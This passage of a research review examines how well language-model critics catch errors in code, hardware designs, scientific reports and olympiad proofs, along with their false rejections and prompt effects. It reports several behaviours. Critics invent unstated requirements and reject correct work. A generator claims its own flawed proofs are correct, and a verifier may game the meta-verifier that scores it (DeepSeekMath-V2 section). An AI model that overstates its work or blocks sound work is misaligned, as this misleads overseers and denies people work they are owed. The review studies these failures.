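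Outside reviewers also raised false alarms of their own. Song sorted their 1,995 false findings by keyword and classed 187 as errors in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool specific to the generator's environment didn't exist. An engineering team could have the same problem when a critic hasn't heard of a recent software library. A link to the library's documentation would settle the dispute faster than another round of review.

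Song also tested for the mixed pair's advantage in another group's dataset of 900 answers by GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B, 649 of which contained errors. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review by Claude 3 Opus did not reproduce the gain. The share of wrong answers caught changed by 0.5 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2. This is a weak test, because the models date from early 2024 and the task was only to label each answer as right or wrong.

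### How reliable the records are

Song is the only author of the three preprints, and none has been formally peer reviewed. The records of the Claude reviews contain no raw model output, so apart from the excluded run they are unverified, as Song puts it, "rather than known to be clean". Claude's fresh-context results varied widely. The headline comparison uses the first run, which matched 56 errors, while the others matched 37 and 29. The main pattern held across runs, since even the worst mixed pair matched more errors (44.7%) than the best Claude pair (42.7%). But these pairs reuse the same few runs, so they aren't independent confirmations.

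The matching program is another weak point. In the October study, a finding needed two points to count and got three for naming the right line, so a reviewer could get credit for a mistaken complaint about that line. The program also compared keywords with Korean descriptions of the errors. In the first run, 20 of Claude's 30 fresh-context reviews were in English, so the program may have missed some correct findings in them. Nobody checked by hand how often the October matches were right. GPT-5.4 also might have been able to read the answer files, because it ran as an agent with access to its working directory and Song has no record of which directory that was. None of its findings mention those files.

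The first paper was also reviewed with the method it describes. A new session found 15 errors in Song's draft, and a later one found 10 more in the references, including invented co-authors. The published version still attributed two percentages to Tsui that don't appear in Tsui's paper, and claimed that fresh-context review had come first in all three runs. Song corrected the percentages after checking every citation against its source, and the claim about the three runs after re-examining the session records, both of which are outside checks.

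### Telling the critic to attack

Song's reviewers got a neutral request to verify the draft. An adversarial instruction should make a critic less likely to approve, which could raise both its recall and its false rejection rate. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) shows this tradeoff with a related prompt change. GPT-4o judged whether programs met their requirements, and on one set of short problems it wrongly accepted 19 defective programs and wrongly rejected 184 correct ones. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, it accepted no defective programs but rejected 451 correct ones, or about 14 more wrong rejections for each additional defective program it caught.

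In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), a critic challenged the review of the code instead of the code itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as generator, reviewer and critic. The generator wrote solutions to 105 programming problems, and the reviewer examined each one. The reviewer and critic then exchanged text until they agreed, for up to five rounds, before the generator changed anything. The study used test suites to determine which programs were correct.

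| Procedure | Problems solved | Hard problems solved, out of 57 |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 77% | 35 |
| Self-critique by the generator | 77% | 35 |
| One separate reviewer | 77% | 36 |
| Two separate reviewers | 75% | 34 |
| Three reviewers and one that combines their verdicts | 82% | 39 |
| Reviewer and critic | 87% | 43 |

A plain review by a separate agent produced no measurable improvement, even with two reviewers. With a reviewer and a critic together, the generator solved about ten more problems than in its first drafts. However, this setup also let the generator edit and resubmit its program repeatedly until a review found no problems, whereas with one or two reviewers it edited only once. A fair test of the critic would allow the same number of revisions with a single reviewer.

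On a second benchmark, the same procedure did worse than a single reviewer. The agents reviewed 100 real code changes, and another model compared their comments with those of human reviewers. The F1 was 0.457 with the critic and 0.495 with a single reviewer. Qiu and Gill found two causes in the transcripts. Sometimes the critic accepted all the reviewer's doubtful findings and added more. In another case, it raised a real bug but withdrew it after the reviewer gave a confident rebuttal that cited no code.

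They then changed only the prompts. The critic had to agree, cite code that contradicted a finding, or state a concern that it couldn't prove. The reviewer had to answer a concern by citing code that confirmed or refuted it. The F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the procedures they compared. Qiu and Gill designed the new prompts after studying failures on the same benchmark, so the improvement may be smaller on other code. But the experiment suggests that requiring evidence can matter more than instructing an agent to disagree, because neither agent can then win by sounding sure.

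Using more reviewers doesn't by itself prevent this kind of agreement. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in which more than 80 agents, including some told to refute such claims, unanimously agreed that the OpenSSL encryption library had a particular flaw. A single empirical test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

### Improvements scored by the models involved

Technical documents have no test suite, so two studies of adversarial review relied on scores given by models. In *TriAdReview*, Zhou, Dai and Ling (2026) had DeepSeek v4 Pro write documents for five tasks under three setups: alone, with one reviewer model for one round, or with two reviewer models for two rounds. The reviewers came from other companies. The prompt called the first a "devil's advocate" and told it to challenge design decisions. It called the second a "proposal destroyer" and told it to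 find ways to crash the system or lose data. When DeepSeek rejected a suggestion, a model other than the one that had made it settled the dispute. The researchers ran each combination of task and setup five times, for a total of 75 runs.

The average score, out of 50, rose from 23.8 for DeepSeek alone to 26.2 with both reviewers, a gain of 10.1%. Scores rose by 27.6% for a security audit, 20.8% for code and 15.6% for an architecture design. The score for a proposal review barely changed (−0.8%), and the score for requirements analysis fell by 7.5%.

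Zhou and colleagues describe the two scorers as independent, but one was DeepSeek, the generator, and the other was mimo-v2.5-pro, the "proposal destroyer". The 10.1% gain comes from DeepSeek's scores, while mimo-v2.5-pro's scores showed a gain of 2.7%, which was not significant. DeepSeek wrote both the reviewed and the unreviewed documents, so a preference for its own writing wouldn't explain the gain. A bigger problem is that DeepSeek can't mark down errors it fails to detect, which are the ones an outside reviewer is supposed to catch.

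The scores also give little evidence about reliability, because most of the gain came from novelty and clarity, which can improve without the document containing fewer errors. Scorers rated completeness, technical depth, feasibility, novelty and clarity. Of the 2.4 points gained overall, novelty accounts for 1.1, clarity for 0.6, feasibility for 0.2 and completeness for 0.1.

The loss on requirements analysis is more informative, because the cause is visible in the documents. The devil's advocate proposed removing things that the task required, such as a module for real-time sentiment analysis. The documents shrank by 17% on average, and their completeness score fell from 4.4 to 2.8 out of 10. When Zhou and colleagues told this reviewer to look for missing requirements instead, the gap narrowed, but DeepSeek alone still scored higher. They explain that telling a reviewer to challenge a document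 encourages cutting, which helps an overbuilt design but harms a list that should be complete. This remains a hypothesis, because they tested only one task of that kind. The reviewers also saw only the first 3,000 characters of each document, a limit set to save computation, so they may have judged some designs without seeing all of them.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the adversarial instruction, because no version used the same two reviewers with neutral prompts. The full system also differed from DeepSeek alone in its reviewers and rounds of revision, and it cost seven times as much.

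Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, tested self-critique at Trane Technologies, a maker of heating and cooling equipment. GPT-5-chat wrote a project plan for a system that collects sensor data, listed exactly three flaws in the plan and revised it. The same model then compared the two plans and chose the revised one in all ten trials. An earlier procedure repeated the request until two successive answers were similar. Its output won 75 of 100 comparisons with a first answer.

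Ten wins out of ten are weak evidence that critique is better than repetition, since a procedure that wins 75% of the time would win all ten trials about one time in eighteen. All ten trials also used the same prompt. Requiring exactly three flaws prevents an empty review, but it forces the critic to invent flaws in a sound plan and to stop at three in a bad one. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that the critique may name three matters of style instead of substance, and that readers can't tell which from the verdict counts. They had a person check 20 of the model's verdicts, but those verdicts were about a different method, which adds equipment data to the prompt.

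### Planted errors as ground truth

OpenAI faced the same difficulty in 2024, when it trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based critic for code. According to *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, human raters struggled to verify obscure complaints about unmodified code and to notice what a critique had missed. They agreed with each other more often when they had a description of a known bug, so contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, checking that an existing critic missed them at least some of the time.

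Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on bugs ChatGPT had made. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone and caught about as many real bugs. The sample of ChatGPT's bugs was biased because it included only those that a person had already noticed.

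Planted errors let an experimenter count misses and fairly compare recall between reviewers who read the same drafts. They are less suitable for measuring precision because, as Song acknowledges, a genuine defect that nobody planted is counted as a false finding. Each of Song's drafts also contained five errors, so the experiments can't show how often a critic would reject a correct draft. They didn't include revisions either, so they provide no repair or damage rate for the break-even formula.

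Claude planted the errors in Song's set, and a model can deliberately plant only errors that it can recognise as errors, at least at the time. The set therefore largely lacks mistakes caused by gaps in Claude's knowledge, although these mistakes are the most likely to form a shared blind spot. How hard planted errors are to find also depends on who plants them and how. OpenAI's inserted bugs were typically harder for people to spot than its natural ones, which someone had already caught. Recall on planted errors is therefore not a reliable measure of recall on a project's own defects.

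Model-given scores don't require planted errors, and they can show whether a particular model rates a document higher after revision. They can't provide an error rate, and they can fall when a document improves, because a judge with the same misconception as the generator would give a lower score to a revision that corrected it.

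## Reviewers tested on real defects in code, hardware and scientific results

Planted errors show whether a critic can find faults that someone already knew how to make. To test it on faults nobody planted, researchers can collect model-written programs and use a test suite or simulation that the critic never sees to identify the wrong ones. Two studies from 2026 did this. Critics missed most of the defects in the one that used short Python functions. In the other, which used mainly model-written hardware designs, they missed very few but rejected a lot of correct work.

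### Defects that survive the visible tests

Dong used 540 short programming problems that each come with two test suites. Claude Haiku 4.5 received the smaller suite and wrote two solutions to each problem. Dong discarded the 60 solutions that failed these visible tests and ran the rest on the larger, hidden suite, where 910 passed and 110 failed. GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from another company, then reviewed all 110 defective programs and 150 of the correct ones eight separate times. For each review, it received the specification, the visible tests and the program.

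| Programs flagged | After one pass | After eight passes |
|---|---|---|
| Defective (union recall) | 10.7% | 30.0% |
| Correct (false rejections) | about 4.5% | 16.0% |

The critic was still finding new defects on the eighth pass, which added 1.9 points of recall. However many extra passes one counts, recall rose by about 1.7 points for each one-point rise in false rejections. But correct programs outnumbered defective ones eight to one, so a team reviewing all 1,020 programs would have to look into about five correct ones for each additional defective one it caught.

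Programs that passed eight reviews by another company's model were only slightly less likely to be defective, at an estimated 9.2% compared with 10.8% of all programs before review. The estimate assumes that the critic would treat all 910 correct programs as it treated the 150 it reviewed. About 841 programs would then get through all eight passes without a flag, and 77 of those would be defective. The visible tests had already removed the easier defects, so the critic's recall on everything Haiku got wrong could be higher.

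A critic can also flag a defective program without finding its fault. Dong kept the full text of one pass, in which the critic flagged 9 of the 110 defective programs. It described the actual failure in five to seven of those nine, depending on how the verdicts of the two raters, who often disagreed, are combined.

### What changes a critic's score

Dong added one sentence to the critic's rulebook of standing instructions, telling it to find what the visible tests do not cover, and tried this on 56 defective and 56 correct programs. In a single pass, the critic flagged 25 of the defective programs, up from 10. It also flagged seven more of the correct programs than before.

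The generator then revised its programs once in response to the review. The share that passed the hidden tests was 5.4 percentage points higher with the added sentence than without it (six more programs out of 112, 95% interval −0.9 to 12.1). The sentence clearly made the critic raise more flags, but the experiment didn't establish that it led to better code.

Over eight passes on the full set, the same sentence raised recall from 30.0% to 60.9%, but it also raised the share of correct programs rejected from 16.0% to 36.7%. A clean review would then be somewhat more reliable, with about 7% of unflagged programs defective instead of 9.2%.

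The score also depends on which findings count. The results so far include only blockers. Dong rescored the same reviews with a rule that counts any finding, and compared Terra with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from the same company as the generator.

| Defective / correct programs flagged in eight passes | Blockers only | Any finding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.0% / 16.0% | 34.5% / 19.3% |
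| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% / 3.3% | 59.1% / 34.0% |

Terra looks eight times as good as Sonnet at finding defects under the first rule, but Sonnet finds far more under the second. Sonnet's reviews raised objections to many of the programs but seldom rated them serious enough to block the work.

The two models' sampling settings also differed. Sonnet ran at temperature 0, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, while Terra's answers varied. Repeated passes find little new when the answers barely change, and seven extra passes gained Sonnet only 3.0 points, compared with 19.3 for Terra. The gap between them grew from 10.1 points after one pass to 26.4 after eight. Dong's comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the sampling, so it doesn't show that a critic from another company catches more. Models from one company also differ: GPT-6 Astra, from the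 same company as Terra, reached 32.7% recall in four passes while flagging 10.7% of the correct programs.

### Behaviour the specification never settled

In a total of 20 passes, three models never flagged 57 of the 110 defective programs. To find out why, Dong had two models read the specifications, and they agreed that in 44 of the 57 cases the specification doesn't determine the answer the hidden tests expect. Suppose a task asks for the largest number in a list, and a hidden test expects `None` for an empty list. A function that raises an error on an empty list would fail that test, but a critic given only the task would have no basis for flagging it.

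There is reason for some caution about the figure of 44. An earlier rating of the same 57 programs attributed the defects in 46 of them to gaps in the visible tests, which never tried the failing input. The explanation changed when the new raters first asked whether the specification determined the answer. One of these raters was also the AI agent that ran the study and wrote the rating rules. Another research group provides some outside support, having independently listed twelve problems from one of the benchmarks as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Eleven of those problems are ones that Dong's defective programs were written for, and the raters had judged that the specification left the answer undetermined in nine of the eleven.

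Unclear specifications don't fully explain the misses. A third model, answering a somewhat different question, judged that the specification left the answer open for 38 of the 57 missed programs, but also for 23 of the 53 that a critic had flagged. Critics evidently flag many programs with unclear specifications, though perhaps not for the right reason. The third model gave conflicting judgments on 4 of the 11 programs it saw twice.

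Dong tested this explanation more directly in a small experiment on 32 of the missed programs. A model was shown the inputs that failed, but not the expected answers, and added a rule to each specification. The critic then correctly described the failure in 9 of the 32 cases, compared with none when it was given the original specification or one with an irrelevant addition of the same length. The nine successes came from only five problems, so chance remains a possible explanation (p = 0.06). In 23 cases the model's rule contradicted the hidden tests, and the critic succeeded in none of those. If a team has a model guess at missing requirements, its critic could therefore end up enforcing the wrong rules.

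### Hardware modules

In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested critics on register-transfer-level code, which describes how a chip moves and combines data at each tick of its clock. Engineers normally simulate such code, which takes time, so a reviewer that could judge it by reading would be useful. Mahmud assembled 114 pairs of modules. The modules in each pair were written to the same specification, but one passes its simulation tests and the other fails. The fault is a language model's own mistake in 97 pairs and was inserted by engineers in the other 17. Twelve models saw one module at a time and judged it correct or buggy without running it. The table gives results for seven of them.

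| Critic | Buggy modules accepted | Correct modules rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |

Together, the twelve critics rejected correct modules 325 times and accepted buggy ones 59 times, or 5.5 false rejections for every missed bug. This ratio depends heavily on the choice of models. The four least accurate critics made 219 of the 325 false rejections, and Llama alone missed 30 of the 59 bugs. Claude Haiku 5.5 missed four bugs and rejected two correct modules, so reviewing by reading doesn't inherently cause the imbalance.

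The ratio also comes from a set in which half of the modules are buggy. If only one module in ten were buggy, the same error rates would produce about 50 false rejections for every missed bug.

Mahmud read the rejections and found three recurring causes. Some critics misapplied the rules of the language, for example by claiming that a shifted number would lose its upper bits even though the language widens the number before shifting it. Others invented timing or reset requirements that weren't in the specification. Critics also objected to legal constructs from a newer version of the language.

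### Why the two studies disagree about missed defects

Terra missed 89% of the defective Python programs in a single pass, while eleven of the twelve hardware critics missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules. Differences between the two studies could explain most of this gap.

Dong kept only defects that a set of visible tests had missed. Mahmud had no such filter, so the set could include obviously wrong modules. Mahmud also removed tasks whose specification was incomplete or contradicted the reference design, the kind of task Dong's raters blamed for most of the misses. The hardware specifications had a median length of 132 words, compared with 41 for the Python problems, so they could describe the code's intended behavior in more detail.

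The critics also had different jobs. Mahmud's had to answer "correct" or "buggy", or abstain, while Dong's had to decide whether a fault was serious enough to block the work. The models differed too. Most of the hardware bugs came from Qwen2.5-Coder, an older family of coding models whose mistakes may be easier to spot than Haiku 4.5's.

Another of Dong's experiments suggests that the task matters at least as much as the critic. Terra reviewed scientific programs that no visible tests had screened. In one pass it flagged 61.7% of the defective programs, almost six times its rate on the Python problems, but also 19.8% of the correct ones. The scientific tasks differed from the Python problems in length and subject too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of screening.

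A team that runs its tests before asking for a review is closer to Dong's situation. The 97% figure comes from a benchmark without such a filter, so the team shouldn't expect a critic to catch that share of the remaining defects.

### Real and artificial defects

Benchmarks often use artificial bugs, which a program makes by changing one element of correct code, such as replacing "and" with "or". For 42 of the hardware designs, Mahmud had both an artificial bug and a real bug written by a language model. The twelve critics missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the artificial one in 9 of 504 (1.8%). The correct module was the same in both cases, and critics rejected it about equally often, 22% and 21% of the time.

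The comparison is unusually well controlled because the design, the specification and the critics stay the same. Mahmud attributes the difference to artificial changes standing out from the surrounding code, while a model's mistakes sit in code that looks right throughout. The difference went the same way for ten of the twelve models. But the 504 reviews cover only 42 designs, and Llama accounts for nine of the 28 real bugs missed, so the factor of three is a rough estimate.

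Dong found a much larger gap in the same direction. Over eight passes, Terra flagged 90 of 92 programs with inserted defects, compared with 33 of the 110 with natural defects. It had flagged 11 of the 92 before the defects were inserted, so it was evidently reacting to the defects. But the inserted and natural defects came from different problems, and the inserted ones didn't have to pass the same selection, so the gap isn't due only to whether the defects were inserted or natural.

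Both results suggest that recall on artificial defects overstates recall on a project's own defects. Mahmud's false rejection rate barely changed between the two kinds of bug, so artificial defects may still be adequate for measuring that rate, provided that the versions treated as correct really are correct.

### Prompts that make critics reject correct work

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* found that GPT-4o rejected more correct programs when it had to explain its verdicts, and even more when it also had to fix the code. With both requests in the prompt, it rejected 73.2% of the correct programs in one problem set and 87.9% in another, compared with 26.2% and 35.9% when it answered only yes or no.

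Other models reacted less strongly. On the first problem set, the longer prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's false rejections from 26.2% to 36.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 25.6% to 34.1%. Asking for an explanation without a fix lowered false rejections for one small open model, Mistral Small 3.1, from 35.9% to 31.1%, but the model also accepted more defective programs. In the paper's breakdown of 4,190 false rejections, about 48% rested on broad claims of faulty logic, often without a testable example, and 14% relied on requirements that nobody had stated.

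These prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation. Mahmud tested whether the order matters, using three models that rejected many correct hardware modules. In half of the conditions the model gave its reason before its verdict, and in half it had to trace the module's behaviour step by step.

| Average accuracy of three critics | No instruction to trace | Instruction to trace |
|---|---|---|
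| Verdict, then reason | 73.5% | 72.2% |
| Reason, then verdict | 81.4% | 86.7% |

Tracing the logic helped only when the model did it before giving a verdict. When the verdict came first, the model sometimes worked out the right answer too late. Gemma 4, for example, declared a module correct, then wrote out its behaviour and concluded that it was buggy. The original prompt, which put the verdict first, produced 15 such contradictions across all the models. When the reason came first, the models judged all 15 cases correctly.

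For some critics, the new prompt reduced false rejections but let more bugs through. GPT-4.1's false rejections fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, while the share of buggy modules it accepted rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. GPT-4.1 mini's missed bugs rose from 2.6% to 14.0%. Gemma 4 rejected fewer than half as many correct modules as before and missed no more bugs. Critics that already reasoned at length changed little.

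Voting was less useful. Mahmud drew five answers from each of three models and took the majority, which left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered that of the other two by up to 1.3 points. All five answers agreed on 93% to 94% of the modules, including many that the model got wrong. GPT-5.4's majority answer was wrong on 38 modules, and on 28 of those all five answers were wrong.

A second opinion was more useful when it came from a different model. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 219 of the 228 modules, and 217 of those shared verdicts were right. A team could accept the shared verdicts and simulate the other nine modules. However, Mahmud chose this pair after seeing the results, and each model alone was right about 97% of the time.

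Even a correct rejection may give the generator bad advice. Mahmud had other models check the explanations for 1,309 correct rejections, and a person checked every explanation the models called false. About 94% of the explanations identified the real defect. Llama, however, labelled 74% of the buggy modules buggy but correctly explained only 41% of the buggy modules. In the study of Python programs, GPT-4o judged its own explanations for its correct rejections on the first problem set. It rated 98.2% of them correct about the symptom but only 59.1% correct about the type of bug. The symptom may be enough for a person who already has the code open, but a generator that revises whatever the critic identifies as the cause could change the wrong line.

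### Scientific code, results and data

Dong also tested critics on three kinds of scientific work. The first involved natural defects in programs that Haiku wrote for individual steps of research calculations from a benchmark called SciCode. Tests written by scientists sorted the programs into 81 defective and 150 correct ones for review. Terra again made eight passes, without access to any tests.

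The first prompt presented the whole research problem as the task, although each program covered only one step. Terra flagged 87.7% of the defective programs and 68.7% of the correct ones, sometimes because the code didn't solve the rest of the problem. Dong then rewrote the prompt to name the step under review, treat the larger problem as background and exempt earlier functions. With the new prompt, Terra flagged 72.8% of the same defective programs and 36.0% of the same correct ones.

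Some of the lost recall was probably not useful, because a critic that objects to the missing parts of a problem will flag defective programs along with correct ones, without identifying the actual defects. Flags became more informative in the second version, where the critic was twice as likely to flag a defective program as a correct one, compared with 1.3 times as likely in the first. With a single pass of the new prompt, it was 3.1 times as likely, though it found fewer defects.

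For the other two kinds of work, Dong constructed the faults. In one experiment, Dong took 74 correct programs and built a small report around each, containing the program, its inputs, a log of the run, a results file and a paragraph stating the result. Dong then made a faulty copy of each report. In 49 copies, the files disagreed, for instance because the paragraph gave a number with the wrong sign. In the other 25, Dong wrote the same wrong number into the log, the results file and the paragraph, so that everything matched except the code.

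A program that traced every number to its source flagged all 49 inconsistent reports and none of the 25 consistent fabrications. Terra flagged 23 of those 25, and its objection was sound in 21 cases. It usually worked out the answer from the code by hand. In one case, it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1000. The program could not do this because it only compares files with one another.

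Rerunning the program can also expose a fabrication, and it caught 70 of the 74 faults. In the other four, the altered result was so close to zero that the difference fell within the allowed rounding error. The critic is therefore most useful when rerunning the work is impractical or impossible, but in those cases the calculation may also be too long for a model to do by hand.

Terra also flagged 12 of the 74 clean reports. Dong read these one by one and decided eight of the objections were right. Some reports said the program had read its inputs from a file when the inputs were written into the code, and others gave a wrong unit. Counting all 12 as false alarms would have tripled the critic's apparent error rate on clean reports.

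For the data experiment, Dong took samples of 120 rows from four physical-science tables and inserted one of seven faults into half of them. A validator, a program written in advance from each table's description, checked for problems such as impossible values and duplicated rows.

| Samples flagged | 140 with a constructed fault | 140 clean |
|---|---|---|
| Validator | 92 | 0 |
| Terra, four passes | 65 | 4 |
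| Either | 112 | 4 |

Most of what the critic added required some understanding of the measurements. For example, it flagged an average radius of 1.6 as impossible for three atoms whose radii span 135 picometres. Dong had converted the average to another unit. The critic found none of the samples with duplicated rows and none in which Dong had shuffled the values to be predicted. Finding these defects requires comparing many rows, which a short program does easily if its author thinks to include the check. Haiku, the other critic, flagged 67 of the 140 clean samples, and for at least 48 of them it misstated something as simple as the number of rows or columns.

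### Defects that get lost between rounds

The critic in these experiments had no earlier findings to track, but code review in real projects often takes several rounds, with new code in each. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MCR-Bench, a benchmark built from 2,269 review tasks in public software projects. In each task, the code's author had revised it in response to comments. In each round, the model has to list the defects and say whether each one is new, still open, resolved, or back after an earlier repair.

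Current models had only modest success at finding the defects, and they often got the status of those they found wrong. They did worse as the number of rounds increased, forgetting defects from earlier rounds and confusing resolved problems with new ones. This problem differs from the one in Song's experiments, where extra rounds over an unchanged draft mostly added false findings. The UT Austin rule that every numbered finding must get an answer is a partial remedy.

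The benchmark's labels come from human reviewers' comments, which a language model turned into records of defects and developers then checked. Any defect the reviewers overlooked is missing from the list, so Zheng and colleagues measure how well a model matches a human review, not how many of the code's defects it finds.

In Dong's own project, Claude, an agent under Dong's direction, designed and ran the studies and wrote the reports, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed each report with access to the raw records. The general-code reports took between 3 and 21 rounds to pass review. In every case, the second-to-last round still produced substantive findings, and many of the later findings concerned repairs Claude had made in response to earlier rounds. Dong found that the reviewer recomputed figures reliably but was unreliable at judging what they meant.

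One serious mistake got past the project's automated checks. In one experiment, the critic made 384 readings of the wrong programs. The checks passed because they tested whether the code was identical in every condition, and every condition contained the same wrong program. The agent discovered the mistake when it noticed that a program returned the exact answer the hidden tests were supposed to have rejected. No person rated or adjudicated anything in the project, and Astra was also one of the critics under study, so other errors that look right to a language model may remain.

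### What a passed test proves

Most of these results treat a test suite as ground truth, but a test suite can fail correct work or pass defective work. Mahmud collected 120 pairs of modules, then found that six of the supposedly buggy modules had sound logic and failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Removing those six cut the critics' apparent misses from 118 to 59. All twelve critics failed on one module in the final set, where the specification disagreed with the reference design that the tests accept. Some programs labelled defective in Dong's scientific code may also be correct, since an independent audit of the benchmark found contradictory specifications and tests that reject valid solutions.

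Tests may also pass work that is wrong, and a critic that rightly objects is then scored as mistaken. To look for such cases, Dong had Terra review the 150 correct Python programs again, and it flagged 20. Another model extracted the inputs that Terra had complained about, and Dong ran each program and the benchmark's own solution on them. The results differed for two programs, on inputs that the hidden tests don't cover. They agreed for nine, and for the other nine the complaint contained no usable input. At least on these short problems, there is little sign that many of the false rejections identified real defects.

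That may not be true of larger projects, where people want more from a change than passing tests. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in 2026 that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written patches that had passed their tests. Maintainers also care whether code is readable and fits the rest of the project, so this figure isn't a defect rate. But a study that scores critics by tests alone would count every objection to those patches as a false rejection, including objections a maintainer would share.

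## Working systems in mathematics, security research and software teams

Outside experiments, a self-critique loop is usually one part of a larger system that also includes searches, tests, repeated attempts and people. Contest graders, software maintainers and users judge these systems. Their verdicts can show what a loop can achieve on problems much harder than a short Python function, but seldom which part of the system was responsible, because few teams rerun the system without the critic.

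### Proofs for the Mathematical Olympiad

Contest proofs suit a critic better than most engineering work does. The problem statement contains all the premises, and a single invalid step is enough to reject an argument. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop for such proofs out of prompts alone, with one model as both generator and critic:

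1. The model writes a solution. The prompt tells it to put rigour first and to report partial results instead of guessing.
2. The model reviews and improves its draft. Gemini 2.5 Pro can spend at most 32,768 tokens (fragments of words) on reasoning per request, and the first step almost always uses them up, so this step gives it a second allowance.
3. The model, now acting as critic, checks the solution step by step and writes a "bug report". It may not repair anything. It labels each fault either a critical error, which breaks the argument, or a justification gap, where the conclusion may be true but the argument is incomplete. After a critical error, it skips the steps that depend on it. After a gap, it assumes the conclusion and carries on.
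4. Optionally, the model rereads the bug report and deletes mistaken findings.
5. The model revises the solution, and the loop returns to step 3. If the model disagrees with a finding, it rewrites the passage to prevent the misunderstanding.
6. The loop accepts a solution that passes five separate checks, and gives up on one that keeps showing critical errors or major gaps.

Huang and Yang ran this whole procedure several times independently on each problem to get a correct solution. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5.

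For comparison, Huang and Yang used results from MathArena, an independent evaluation project that had each model write 32 solutions per problem and choose the best one for human graders. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. Huang and Yang give their own score as 85.7%, although five out of six is 83.3%. They published every proof as evidence but named no outside grader, so the loop's proofs and the baseline's may not have been graded to the same standard.

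A second contest provides better evidence because Huang and Yang couldn't have adjusted their prompts to its problems and didn't run the test themselves. After they had released their code, MathArena ran it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students. The loop scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 human participants. Gemini alone scored 57.7%, enough for 92nd place.

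Huang and Yang argue that the difference isolates the contribution of their pipeline. That is true of the pipeline as a whole, but the pipeline adds new prompts, a second reasoning allowance, criticism, a strict acceptance rule and repeated attempts all at once. Some of the gain probably did not come from the critic, because they saw drafts improve noticeably in the second step, before any bug report existed.

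They also didn't measure the critic's error rates. From long use, they judge that it seldom misses a critical error and that a few more runs would very likely catch any it missed. Extra runs help only with errors that the critic sometimes catches, not with shared blind spots. The loop failed on the sixth problem with all three models. Gemini's attempted proof relied on the false claim that every tile in a grid must lie entirely within one of two regions.

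### A critic trained to report real faults

Huang and Yang's critic was an ordinary model with a careful prompt. At the Chinese company DeepSeek, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained one instead. Mathematicians marked model-written proofs of contest problems as complete (1), sound with minor errors (0.5) or fatally flawed (0). Reinforcement learning then rewarded the critic, which they call a verifier, for giving marks close to the experts':

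reward = 1 − |verifier's mark − expert's mark|

A verifier can earn this reward in full by giving a flawed proof the right mark and inventing the reason, much as Llama often rejected buggy hardware modules without identifying the bug. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second critic, a "meta-verifier", to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the mark, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its marks remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied those quality scores, so they may be too high if the verifier had learned to write reports that the meta-verifier rates well.

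The generator had a different weakness. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same reply, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues began to reward it for honest self-assessment as well as for good proofs:

reward = 0.76 × (proof's mark) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment)

If the self-assessment gives valid reasons whenever its mark is right, the possible extremes are these:

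| Proof | Generator's own verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 1.00 |
| Complete | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Complete | 0 |

Admitting a failure earns something and hiding it earns nothing, but repairing the proof before submitting it earns the most.

For the hardest problems, the finished model both writes and reviews proofs in a loop. It starts with 64 proofs and reviews each one 64 times, which makes 4,096 reviews before it revises anything. In each round, it takes the 64 best proofs, pairs each with eight reviews (preferably ones that found faults) and writes a revised proof for each of the 512 pairs. The loop ends when a proof passes all 64 of its reviews, or after 16 rounds.

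Mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring proof for each problem. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

Shao and colleagues don't report expert grades for the same contests without the loop. They did vary the number of revisions allowed on 31 problems from the 2024 Olympiad shortlist, and scores rose substantially as that number increased to seven. But their own verifier scored those proofs, and the generator had been trained to get high scores from it. Some of the rise could come from revisions that raised the verifier's score without making the proofs more correct.

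The expert grades are more useful for judging how reliable a clean review was. Every proof that fully solved its problem had passed all 64 reviews. Where the model failed, it typically identified real faults in its own proofs. A critic that approved everything could not have separated these two groups, so a clean review gave some assurance that a proof was correct. However, the three contests contain only 24 problems, and the word "typically" does not give an error rate.

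### Research mathematics

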